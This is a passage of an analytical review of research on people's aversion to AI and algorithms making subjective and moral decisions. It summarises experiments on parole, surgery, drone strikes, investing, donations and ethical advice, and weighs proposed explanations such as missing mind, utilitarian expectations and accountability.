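She supposes that a person evaluating an answer combines what she can see of its quality with what she already believes about its source. She may also simply dislike one kind of source. In simplified notation, the gap between her evaluations of the same answer from a human and from a machine is:

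aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed machine ability) + (dislike of the machine − dislike of the human)

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to her prior beliefs. Suppose she rates the ability of humans at 7 and of machines at 5, and dislikes neither. For a sum she can easily check, w might be 0.1, making the gap 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. For a question whose answer she can hardly assess, w might be 0.8, making the gap 1.6. Doubts about machines' ability therefore matter most when quality is hard to see, while a dislike of machines has the same effect on every question.

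Antoniou recruited 349 people in the United Kingdom in March 2025. Each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and earned 50 pence for every accurate judgment. Some participants received objective questions, such as what happens to the price of apples when a government introduces a 24 percent tax on fruit. Others received subjective ones, such as whether freezing rents in a crowded capital would help more people find a home within five years. Some participants read that the answers came from economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest read nothing about the source. The answers were the same in every case, and three of the five were correct.

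She scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers marked incorrect from the number marked correct. On the subjective questions, the average was 0.94 for answers with the economist label and 0.68 for answers with the chatbot label. On the objective questions, the averages were −0.59 and −0.47, respectively. Either difference could easily have arisen by chance. The economist label's advantage was 0.39 greater on subjective questions than on objective ones, the direction the theory predicts if people doubt the machine's ability, but the standard error of that estimate was 0.50.

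The experiment does not support aversion, but it is weak evidence against a small effect. Antoniou calculates that it had only about a 52 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.34 on the subjective questions. Its chance of detecting an effect the size of the pooled average for subjective tasks, 0.26, would have been even lower. Antoniou also suggests that participants may not have trusted economists much, which would make the chatbots look better by comparison.

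In a further comparison, she found that people accepted answers to objective questions more readily when the answers were labeled as coming from a chatbot or an academic economist. The chatbot label raised scores by 1.16 points over the same answers without a label, and the economist label raised them by 1.04. On subjective questions, neither label reliably changed the score. The groups without a label had fewer than 40 people each, so the comparison needs repeating. If the result holds up, the resistance on subjective questions is to deference in general rather than to machines.

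Antoniou's subjective questions differ from questions of value. Each had an answer that at least 70 percent of academic economists in an earlier survey considered correct, and participants earned money for matching it. The rent question is about a policy's effects. People who agree on those effects may still disagree about whether a government should protect existing tenants at the expense of newcomers.

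### Coders' judgments and participants' perceptions

The weak results on subjectivity may mean that the effect is small, and that Castelo and colleagues' dating advertisements owed their striking result to something else, such as intimacy or the need for tailoring. Or the meta-analyses may have measured subjectivity badly. Perceived task objectivity is a participant's belief, and a coder who sorts published experiments years later can only guess at it. Michel and Siegrist's Swiss participants, for example, considered a court judgment as objective as a weather forecast, which would probably have surprised most coders.

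Objectivity is a stronger predictor when researchers ask participants directly what they want. Michel and Siegrist used each task's average ratings of objectivity and risk to predict how much AI involvement people wanted. At a given level of risk, people wanted about 10.6 points more AI involvement in a task rated 10 points more objective, on scales from 0 to 100. That relationship is strong, but without controlling for risk, the correlation between objectivity and wanted AI involvement across the 17 tasks is only about 0.36. The meta-analyses did not control for risk when they compared tasks, which could help explain why they found so little effect of objectivity.

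But the Swiss result depends heavily on two tasks. Participants placed only composing a song and writing a novel on the subjective half of the scale, and these two account for about two-thirds of the variation in objectivity between tasks. Both are creative, and people may want to keep creative work for humans regardless of how well a machine could do it. The survey also collected ratings only once, so it cannot show which belief came first. People may call a task objective because they already think a machine can do it well.

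Most participants also did not reject machines outright, even for creative work. Only 17 percent wanted no AI involvement in composing a song, and the same share wanted none in writing a novel. The figure was 24 percent for court judgments, the least popular use. Participants who wanted some AI involvement may still have wanted a human to make the final choice.

Coding errors could have hidden part of the effect of subjectivity. If coders had put a fifth of the effects in each group in the wrong category, the observed gap between the groups' averages would be 60 percent of the real one, because each average would mix four parts right with one part wrong. A real gap of 0.12 would then appear as the 0.07 that Zehnle and colleagues found. For a real gap of 0.30 to shrink that far, coders would have had to misplace nearly two in five effects, when random sorting would misplace half. Chance could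 also have reduced the observed gap, so a moderate effect of subjectivity remains possible, but a large one would have been hidden only by chance and serious coding errors together.

Michel and Siegrist raise a further difficulty with the idea of a subjective task, which is that people can judge a song or a novel for themselves by whether they like it, but are much less able to check a diagnosis or a court's decision and so must trust whoever makes it. Consistent with this, participants' trust in AI and in people generally explained 25 percent of the differences between individuals in how much AI they wanted for the objective tasks, but only 6 percent for the two subjective ones.

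This seems to contradict Antoniou, who expects beliefs about the source to matter more on subjective questions, but Antoniou uses "subjective" differently. Antoniou means questions whose answers are hard to assess, whereas Michel and Siegrist's participants could assess the results of the subjective tasks by taste. A moral question can be subjective in either sense, depending on whether a person thinks it has a correct answer that is hard to find or an answer she can check against her own reaction, as she would with a song.

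People probably do trust machines somewhat less on tasks they see as subjective, but the difference by itself is too small and unreliable to support the argument's second premise. If people strongly resist machines on contested value questions, it would have to be mostly because those questions are moral.

### Changes over time

The age of the evidence also matters. When Zehnle and colleagues grouped their effects by period, aversion averaged −0.33 before 2010, −0.47 from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 from 2015 to 2019, and only −0.12 from 2020 onwards. The change was clearest in cognitive responses, which went from −0.51 in the earliest period to 0.02 in the latest. On average, people in recent experiments no longer judged machines to be less competent. Their feelings and behaviour still showed aversion, at −0.17 and −0.19 respectively.

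These figures do not track the same people over time. Researchers in 2021 studied different machines and tasks than researchers did in 2005, so the trend may partly reflect what they chose to study. The period before 2010 also contributed only 14 effects. Still, the trend is what one would expect if aversion depends on beliefs about competence and machines have become visibly more competent. Castelo and colleagues published in 2019, at the end of the more averse period.

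Even the latest group mostly predates today's chatbots. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' collection date from 2022, and the newest in Zehnle and colleagues' collection date from 2023, only a year after ChatGPT was released. The machines in these experiments typically produced a score, a forecast or a recommendation. Of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects, only 13 involved an AI that explained its output, and only 49 involved one with humanlike features. A person who asks a chatbot about euthanasia today gets several paragraphs of reasons in a considerate tone, and can argue back.

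## Objections to machines that make moral decisions

If people strongly resist machine judgment on contested value questions, that resistance should appear more clearly in experiments on moral decisions than in experiments on films and dates. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on moral decisions, nine studies that compared how acceptable people find it for a machine or a human to make the same decision.

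These ratings measure how people feel about machines making moral decisions, but not whether people defer to a machine's judgment. A woman might object to a computer deciding who gets parole and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive her father. But if people thought machines should have no role in moral questions at all, these ratings should reflect that.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

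In the first study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and the other half read that an autonomous computer program would. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for the driver or program to make these decisions, that the driver or program should be the one to make them, and that this should be forbidden. The permissibility rating is the average of the three answers, with the last reversed.

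The human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80, a difference (Cohen's d) of 1.60, which is more than seven times the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' pooled consumer studies. However, the text did not describe a moral dilemma, and someone who doubted that a self-driving car could brake in time would also have given the program a low rating.

The second study concerned parole. Participants read about either CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions, or a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. The committee scored 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. The comparison favoured the committee because its members were specialists while CompNet was a general-purpose computer, and because participants read that parole decisions take account of the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony.

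People in both studies may have objected because they expected the machine to decide badly. Bigman and Gray therefore told participants the outcome in the next four studies. In the third study, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably remain paralysed without an operation that has a 5 percent chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. The doctor scored 2.81 and HealthComp 1.91.

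In the fourth study, a military drone over Baghdad detects a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which misses the man and kills four children. The colonel scored 2.97 and CompNet 1.69.

The descriptions in these two studies may have biased participants against the machine, since they said that the human had a great capacity for both rational thinking and compassion and that the machine totally lacked compassion. When Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without this wording, the gap between the ratings shrank only from 1.28 points to 1.12.

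The fifth study added a version in which the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians. Both deciders scored higher when the strike succeeded, but the gap between them did not reliably change. Across both versions, the colonel averaged 3.53 and CompNet 1.90. In the sixth study, the operation succeeds and Jason regains control of his body. The doctor scored 3.43 and HealthComp 2.71 (d = 0.62). HealthComp scored slightly lower for the decision that cured Jason than the doctor did in the third study for the decision that killed him. That comparison is rough, because the two studies used different participants and descriptions.

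Stating the outcome does not completely remove worries about competence. The three statements are about who should make "these decisions", which include decisions about future patients as well as Jason, and one success is weak evidence of how often the machine would succeed.

### Mediation by mind perception

Bigman and Gray suggest that people object partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. Mind perception refers to the mental capacities that people attribute to something, which psychologists divide into agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feelings such as pain and fear). In the second through sixth studies, participants rated the decision-maker on both, from 1 to 5. In the parole study, the committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while CompNet scored 2.73 and 1.20.

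To test whether these perceptions could explain the objection, the researchers used mediation analysis, which divides the gap in permissibility into parts. The parole study shows how it works:

1. Participants rated CompNet 1.15 points lower than the committee on agency.
2. Among people who read about the same decider and gave it the same experience rating, each extra point of agency went with about 0.68 extra points of permissibility.
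3. Multiplying the two gives 1.15 × 0.68 = 0.78, so the analysis attributes 0.78 points of the gap to agency.

The same calculation gives 2.50 × 0.07 = 0.18 points for experience. The whole gap was 1.62 points, so the two perceptions leave about 0.64 points unexplained.

The table gives the results for all studies with mind ratings, in points on the five-point scale. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

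| Study | Text calls the machine uncompassionate | Gap in permissibility | Through agency | Through experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | no | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Surgery, child dies | yes | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| Drone strike fails | yes | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Drone strike fails, repeat | no | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Drone strike fails or succeeds | yes | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
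| Surgery, child recovers | no | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

A negative remainder means that the machine would have scored slightly higher than the human if people had seen equal minds in both, though chance could explain both negative figures. The remainder was statistically significant only in the parole study and in the drone study with two outcomes. The part through experience was significant in every case except the successful surgery.

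These figures are what one would expect if a perceived lack of mind caused much of the objection. But the split between agency and experience varies across studies. Experience accounts for at least 0.74 points in each study that called the machine uncompassionate and at most 0.54 in the others. In the drone studies, this wording barely changed the size of the objection, but it may have changed which missing capacity people were thinking of.

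The analysis also cannot establish that perceptions of mind cause the objection. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, but they did not control how much mind each person saw in the decider. People may rate a machine's mind lower because they already object to it. In the fifth study, participants saw more mind in the decider when the strike succeeded (an average of 2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although the descriptions of the deciders were the same, which suggests that approval affects mind ratings.

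Another problem is that nearly everyone gave the machines the lowest possible score for experience. In the fifth study, CompNet's average was 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the standard deviation for the colonel was 0.91. Because the machines' scores varied so little, it is hard to tell from the data whether people more readily accept a machine that they think feels more. The estimated link between experience and permissibility therefore comes almost entirely from people who rated the colonel.

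Bigman and Gray have experimental evidence that a person's mental capacities affect whether others think he may make a moral decision. They gave 485 people different descriptions of the colonel and asked how permissible it was for him to decide on a risky strike. He scored 3.27 when the description gave him high agency and 2.71 when it gave him low agency. For high and low experience, the scores were 3.24 and 2.76. Each change moved the rating by only about half a point, whereas the colonel and CompNet had differed by 1.63 points in the fifth study. Either people see a much larger difference between a human mind and a machine's than between the high and low versions of the colonel, or something else contributes, such as concern about who would bear the blame.

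### Three attempts to reduce the objection

The last three studies returned to Jason's operation. In the seventh study, 100 people chose who should make the decision. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after getting a recommendation from HealthComp.

This result counts against the argument's third premise, that people resist a machine's advice as well as its decisions. Two-thirds of participants wanted the machine involved in a moral decision about a child's life, though nearly all wanted a human to make the final decision. The result also fits the pooled consumer studies, in which aversion nearly disappeared when the machine had limited autonomy. But nobody in the study received advice, so the study doesn't show how much weight the doctor or the participants would have given to HealthComp's recommendation. Participants also couldn't choose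 a doctor advised by another doctor, which some of the 64 might have preferred. The researchers call this study and the next relatively inconclusive.

In the eighth study, researchers tried to make the machine seem more capable of feeling. The 240 participants listened to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions or spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have them. The expressive machine scored 2.43 for permissibility and the flat one 2.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

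The recording was a weak test of whether feeling matters, because it raised the experience rating only from 1.14 to 1.95, compared with about 4 for Dr. Jones in the earlier surgery studies. Bigman and Gray also suggest that a machine that claims to have feelings may unsettle people, which could cancel out any benefit. Today's chatbots can express sympathy far more fluently than this recording, so the result is weak evidence about them.

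The ninth study concerned expertise and had two parts. In the first, 201 people chose between the doctor and the machine. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent chose the machine. Seventy-two percent chose the machine when its success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent. The other 28 percent preferred the doctor, even though his decisions would fail five times as often.

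In the second part, 482 people each rated only one decider. They all read that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average, and that the decider they were rating succeeded either 75 or 95 percent of the time. This time the success rate made no reliable difference. The doctor's average rating was 2.94 and the machine's was 2.49. Even the machine with the 95 percent success rate averaged 2.63, somewhat below the average doctor, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

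The two parts differ in their questions as well as in the comparison. Participants are asked in the first part who should decide about Jason, and in the second whether it is acceptable for this machine to make such decisions. A person can, without contradiction, find it unacceptable for machines to decide about surgery and still choose one over a doctor who fails five times as often.

Of the three remedies, only superior expertise led most people to choose the machine as the decision-maker. This remedy would be hard to apply to contested value questions because they have no agreed answers against which to measure a success rate.

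### Whether the objection is specific to morality

Bigman and Gray acknowledge several limits. They chose life-and-death dilemmas to make any objection easy to detect, so they cannot say how far it extends to smaller moral matters. Participants, all from an online platform in the United States and Canada, judged other people's situations and had nothing at stake themselves. Above all, the researchers tested only moral decisions, so the same people might have objected just as much to a machine making other important decisions.

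Testing whether morality affects aversion to algorithms requires changing the moral content of a decision while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Niszczota and Kaszás (2020) did this with investments in *Robo-investment aversion*. In five studies with 3,828 participants, they compared human fund managers or advisers with algorithms. They expected aversion to algorithms to be stronger for "sin stocks", which are shares in companies in morally controversial industries such as tobacco.

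Their first three studies used the permissibility statements from the nine studies. In the first, participants imagined that a manager or an algorithm could exclude controversial companies from their pension fund on moral grounds. They rated the permissibility of this at 2.95 for the manager and 2.64 for the algorithm (d = 0.25). Nobody's life depends directly on this decision, and the objection to the algorithm was much weaker than in any of the first six of those nine studies, which covered driving, parole, surgery and drones.

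The second study compared controversial with ordinary industries. The aversion was weaker for controversial companies (d = 0.47) than for ordinary ones (d = 0.74), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Niszczota and Kaszás suggest that anyone can program an algorithm to avoid tobacco, while finding the bad companies in a respectable industry takes more judgment. The comparison is imperfect because only people in the controversial condition read that the manager could take moral issues into account. The others might have wondered why anyone would exclude ordinary companies.

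The third study found the strongest aversion of the five, with an effect size (d) of 0.75 when the algorithm could exclude controversial companies and 0.88 when it could invest more in them. The study did not include ordinary companies for comparison.

In the last two studies, participants chose between a group of knowledgeable people and a neural network to forecast share prices. The fourth study paid a bonus to anyone who chose the more accurate forecaster. Overall, 52 percent chose the algorithm, so there was no general aversion, but 47.8 percent chose it for controversial companies and 56.5 percent for ordinary ones. In the fifth study, participants learned that the two forecasters had performed about equally well. There, 57 percent chose the humans, and it made no difference whether the companies were controversial. In the two studies combined, whether the companies were controversial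 had no reliable effect.

Moral controversy was associated with weaker aversion in one study, stronger aversion in another and no difference in a third. These results suggest that a moral subject is not enough to produce a strong objection. They do not rule out a special objection to moral decisions, because forecasting the price of a tobacco share is no more a moral judgment than forecasting any other share price. The severe objections in the nine studies may be due in large part to the danger of death and to the human usually being an expert.

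People's resistance also seems to depend on the machine's role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding a moral question from enforcing a rule people have already agreed on, such as a ban on buying from suppliers that use forced labour. Across five studies, consumers rated AI more positively than humans as enforcers. The researchers attribute this to consumers' belief that humans may have ulterior motives and AI does not.

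Contested value questions have no agreed rule to enforce, so this preference does not carry over to them directly. But many people already accept the rules of a religion or profession. A Catholic who asks a chatbot what church teaching implies about fertility treatment is asking it to apply a rule she already accepts, and she may trust it more than a priest she suspects of softening the answer.

It is also uncertain how well the original findings hold up elsewhere. No outside team seems to have repeated the nine studies directly, although Niszczota and Kaszás found aversion in four of their five studies. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) notes that research on how people judge the moral behaviour of AI has produced conflicting results. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants generally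 saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI, but the difference disappeared when both chose to save the person in the car. Evidence from outside North America and Europe is especially limited. Bigman and Gray speculate that people in Japan might object less because they are more used to robots, but they did not test this.

### Decisions with real consequences

People may act differently when something depends on their choice. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, measured effort instead of opinion. They recruited 1,491 Americans who volunteered to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Some read that a group of people would evaluate the message, and others read that an AI would. The researchers recorded how long each volunteer spent writing, without telling them in advance.

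Across all volunteers, the effect was small. Those who expected an AI evaluation wrote for 23 seconds less than those who expected a human one when good messages earned money, and 7 seconds less when they did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Unpaid volunteers with human evaluators wrote for an average of 294 seconds. AI evaluation cut writing time by 11 to 14 percent among the half of volunteers who gave food shortages a lower priority as a social problem, but had no detectable effect among the other half.

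The committed half of the volunteers thought no better of the AI than the other half did. Both halves rated it as less fair than human evaluators and less able to identify good messages, but the committed half worked just as hard. People can therefore think poorly of machine judgment without changing what they do, even in a cause they care about.

Abel and colleagues also told some volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would look for messages that were sympathetic, emotionally powerful and relatable. These volunteers believed that it would reward emotional language, but they did not consider it a better evaluator or put in more effort. As with HealthComp's expressive voice, a more human style did not help. However, although the messages served a moral cause, the AI judged how persuasive they were, which is a subjective question, and did not decide what was right or wrong.

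In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people hesitated to delegate a task to a machine when the result would affect a third party's earnings. Observers were also fairly critical of those who did delegate. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness could explain the reluctance. Doubts about the machine's ability to feel are also an unlikely explanation, because the task was purely mathematical and its only moral element was its effect on another person.

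Four years later, the same two researchers and a colleague did not find this reluctance. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people in Germany worked through ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was a randomly chosen person for some participants and an algorithm for others. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room, and participants saw how often their kind of delegate had failed. Of those who could delegate to a person, 46.1 percent did so, compared with 56.2 percent of those who could delegate to the algorithm.

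The difference could be due to chance. With about 75 people in each group, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6 percentage points less delegation to the machine to 26 points more. An aversion as strong as in the earlier experiment is therefore unlikely. Participants may have been less averse because they could see that the machine was as accurate as the people around them. Feier and colleagues also found that people whose machine had failed got more lenient treatment than people who had failed themselves, which would give a decision-maker another reason to delegate.

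The largest test, *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), used a more fully moral decision. Participants chose between donating a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out one in ten decisions with real money. Before choosing, each participant could delegate the decision, in some cases to an AI and in others to another participant.

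In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students in Germany, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 percent when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent. The pattern did not differ reliably between the two countries or by age, gender or ethnicity.

Half of the participants in the second experiment knew their choice was hypothetical. Among them, 25.9 percent delegated to the AI and 20.7 percent to the person. When the donations were real, the figures were 29.7 and 15.9 percent, so the AI's lead grew from about 5 percentage points to about 14. If the same holds for other moral decisions, hypothetical scenarios like Jason's operation may overstate how hostile people are to machines in practice.

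In the first experiment, 44 percent of participants who delegated to the AI wrote that they did so because it would make a better decision. Only 4 percent of those who delegated to a person gave that reason. However, Hüholt and Szech argue that people partly talk themselves into this belief to justify giving up the responsibility. In the second experiment, participants who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, although they knew the same amount about it in both cases.

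These results contradict the nine studies less directly than they seem to. A doctor has relevant training, while a randomly chosen participant has no special knowledge of which charity is better. Aversion also disappeared in the pooled consumer studies when the human was not an expert. The perspective differs as well, because a person may want to hand off her own hard choice but still object when an official hands one to a machine. The donation experiment may still be the closer model for contested value questions, because people often have to answer these questions for themselves, without an agreed expert.

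Even when the donation was real and an AI was available, about 70 percent of participants made the choice themselves rather than delegate it. They were less reluctant to give up a moral decision when they could give it to a machine.

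## Why people object to moral decisions by machines

The argument from resistance holds only if people's objections last, which depends on what causes them. A machine that seems caring might win over people who object because machines seem unable to feel, but no improvement in machines would be enough for people who dislike letting anyone else settle a moral question for them. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several causes, and more than one may apply. Each has different implications for where the objection should be strongest and what should weaken it.

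| What people may object to | Where the objection should be strongest | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have no mind | decisions that seem to need thought or compassion | machines that seem thoughtful and caring |
| Machines weigh costs and benefits and ignore moral rules | cases where the best outcome requires breaking a rule | machines with a record of respecting rules |
| Machines reduce people to numbers | decisions about one particular person | machines that respond to a person's circumstances |
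| Machines cannot make exceptions | cases that a fixed rule handles badly | machines, or human supervisors, with room to depart from the rule |
| Nobody answers for a machine's mistakes | decisions that may do harm | a person or company that accepts the blame |
| Relying on anyone else's moral judgment | moral questions, whether the source is a human or a machine | reasons that people can assess for themselves |

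### A missing mind

Bigman and Gray's mediation results suggest that people may object because moral decisions seem to require a mind, which machines appear to lack. If so, people would likely object to a machine even if it applied the same rule as a human and reached the same decision.

Some people give this reason themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. One wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness", and another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Even participants who agreed with the robot often refused to credit its moral reasoning. They gave their own reasons for following its advice, for example that fewer people would die, so they apparently agreed with the robot without deferring to it. However, people do not always know what influenced them,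 and these comments may partly rationalize a dislike that has another source.

A machine's lack of a mind does not always deter people from letting it make moral decisions. In Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment, participants delegated a real moral choice to an AI more often than to another person.

If this explanation is right, resistance should fall as machines come to seem more thoughtful. How a machine communicates does affect people's impressions of its mind. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a comparison between a warm chatbot and a competent one. When little was at stake, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotions. When the situation was severe, they attributed more moral agency and emotional capacity to the competent one, particularly when it weighed serious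 consequences and gave utilitarian advice. People can also find a chatbot's advice appealing in itself. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that 57 percent preferred an AI's ethical advice when offered a direct choice between it and a newspaper columnist's.

### Costs, benefits and moral rules

People may also object to how they expect a machine to decide. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) propose that people expect algorithms to maximize some measurable outcome and ignore everything else. This approach resembles consequentialism, the theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, recommends whatever produces the most welfare overall. But many people also accept moral rules, such as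 the rule against killing, that they would not break for a somewhat better outcome.

Dietvorst and Bartels first asked 707 people about seven decisions at a health insurance company, such as who should receive advertisements and which prescribed medicines to cover. Participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to consider only measurable outcomes. The difference averaged 0.83 points on a five-point scale and was similar for all seven decisions.

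In the next study, 706 people rated how likely they were to leave the insurer if an algorithm took over one of these decisions. The average was 1.81 out of 5 for advertising and 3.38 for medicines. The more a decision involved people's sense of right and wrong, the more likely they were to say they would leave, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven decisions.

Moral decisions are often important ones, so the researchers separated the effect of morality from that of importance in a study with 405 people. Participants considered six choices between two groups, from which should receive shopping coupons to which a helicopter should rescue from a flood. They read that a person and an algorithm would perform equally well. On a scale from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm), preferences averaged 4.5 for the decision that participants saw as least a matter of morality and 3.2 for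 the one they saw as most so. Moral conviction still predicted a preference for the person after the researchers controlled for how important each decision seemed. Niszczota and Kaszás had found no consistent effect of moral controversy on investment decisions, but these results suggest that morality can add to people's aversion to algorithms when the decision itself is moral.

The final study tested whether maximizing is the reason. Participants read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines the insurer covers. Half also read that the company would train this decision-maker to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. The 1,500 people who passed a comprehension check rated how likely they would be to leave:

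| Decision-maker | No such training | Training to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training made the employee much less acceptable but changed opinions of the algorithm only a little, as one would expect if people already assume that algorithms maximize. The gap between employee and algorithm fell from 0.81 points to 0.42, so about half of the objection remained when both had instructions to maximize. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect even a trained employee to keep some moral rules in mind. Alternatively, people may have taken "costs and benefits" to mean the insurer's own, and objected to a company saving money on medicine.

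*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of advisors rather than decision-makers, with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In one dilemma, someone hiding with others in a cellar must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding them all. Participants read advice from either a human expert or an AI. The advisor either recommended the killing for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong.

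In the first two studies, participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice, and the size of this gap did not reliably depend on what the advice was. This suggests that participants did not distrust the AI only for being utilitarian, because an AI that refused to sacrifice anyone should then have faced much less distrust. After the researchers controlled for participants' own opinions in the second study, recommending a killing reduced trust in the human advisor more than trust in the AI.

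Other research also suggests that people judge machines less strictly on this point. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, report that people blame a human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for refusing to, but that this difference disappears or reverses for machines. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites three studies in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human.

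A defender of the explanation can reply that one reassuring answer does not change what people expect from a machine in future. Even when participants agreed with the advice, they were less inclined to expect to agree again with an AI than with a human advisor. In the last of the four studies, 377 people compared four unidentified advisors, each of whom had judged three versions of a dilemma about killing one person to save others. When asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 percent picked the one who always recommended the killing, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. Participants most trusted the advisor who always rejected it.

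Some of the distrust might fade if machines came to be seen as respecting rules, but probably only after people had seen them give such answers for a long time. Myers and Everett note that participants tended to rate even the AI above the midpoint of the trust scale, so there may also be less distrust to remove than the comparisons suggest.

### Reducing a person to numbers

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found that when people were evaluated at work, they considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than identical decisions by a human. A mediation analysis linked this to a belief that the algorithm was reductionistic, meaning that it might turn a person's qualities into numbers or ignore the circumstances behind them. A nurse whose patients recover slowly because she takes the hardest cases would have reason to fear both. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge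 (2019) found a similar worry in medicine, where patients preferred human doctors because they thought an AI would overlook what was unique about them.

Bonnefon and colleagues object that patients do not consider how well human doctors account for a patient's unique characteristics. People also overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's recommendations. The worry that machines overlook these characteristics could still cause resistance even if it is unjustified. But the criticism suggests that the worry rests on too favorable a view of human judgment, and might weaken if people examined that view more closely.

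Some people may want a decision-maker that ignores what is particular to them. Bonnefon and colleagues describe growing evidence that groups who fear biased human decisions are the least averse to machines. A job applicant who expects an interviewer to dislike her accent may be glad if only her test score counts.

If this explanation is right, people should resist machines most when a decision concerns a particular person and least when the question is general, much as Qin and colleagues' framework predicts for tasks that need tailoring. A chatbot that asked a woman considering an abortion about her health, family and beliefs might seem more personal than a hurried doctor. People would therefore resist machines that seemed personal less in private dilemmas, but their resistance on general questions would change little.

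### Exceptions and accountability

A human can make an exception when a fixed rule would treat an unusual case badly. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) tested whether people value this freedom by letting students decide who would divide their earnings. In the first study, 60 students worked in pairs, and each earned 10 cents for every slider they moved to the middle of its track on a screen. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen partner and pooled the pair's money. The fair way to divide the total was debatable, because one partner might have worked harder while the other had been lucky.

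Before the work began, 30 other students each chose a rule for dividing the money, and the computer drew one of their choices. The workers did not know which rule it had drawn. For 10 cents, they could choose whether a human or the computer would apply the rule to their pair. The computer would apply it automatically, but the human could switch to another rule after seeing how the pair had done. Fifty-five percent of workers chose the human, 18 percent chose the computer, and 27 percent expressed no preference.

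In the second study, of 58 workers, the human decider would lose a 10-euro payment by changing the rule, and so had little freedom in practice. This time only 14 percent chose the human, 19 percent chose the computer, and 67 percent expressed no preference.

The human in the second study still had a mind, and workers could still have blamed them for an unfair result. Yet few workers would pay for a human who could not easily change the rule. This is evidence that people value minds in moral decisions for what a mind can do. But it comes from small groups of students at a technical university, and the money at stake was modest.

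Only 4 of the 20 human deciders who could change the rule at no cost did so, and all 4 returned to the rule they had originally chosen. They do not seem to have made exceptions for particular workers.

Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, found the opposite preference in another laboratory experiment on redistributing money, where more than 60 percent of participants wanted the algorithm to decide. They investigated whether people would value an algorithm's lack of bias. Jauernig and colleagues had designed their experiment to rule out hidden discrimination, which may have made their algorithm less appealing.

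The computer that those students rejected could only apply a fixed rule. A chatbot can consider unusual circumstances and recommend an exception, so an objection to rigidity may not apply to it. But people do not always want a flexible moral advisor. In Myers and Everett's final study, one advisor rejected killing a person to save 5 others but accepted it to save about 1,000. Participants trusted this advisor less than one who rejected it in both cases.

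People might also object to machines because nobody answers for their mistakes. Some evidence suggests that responsibility weakens when a machine is involved. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage* (2022), people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes research in which people blamed an AI less than a human for the same harmful act and shifted the blame to the AI's designers. But Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash.

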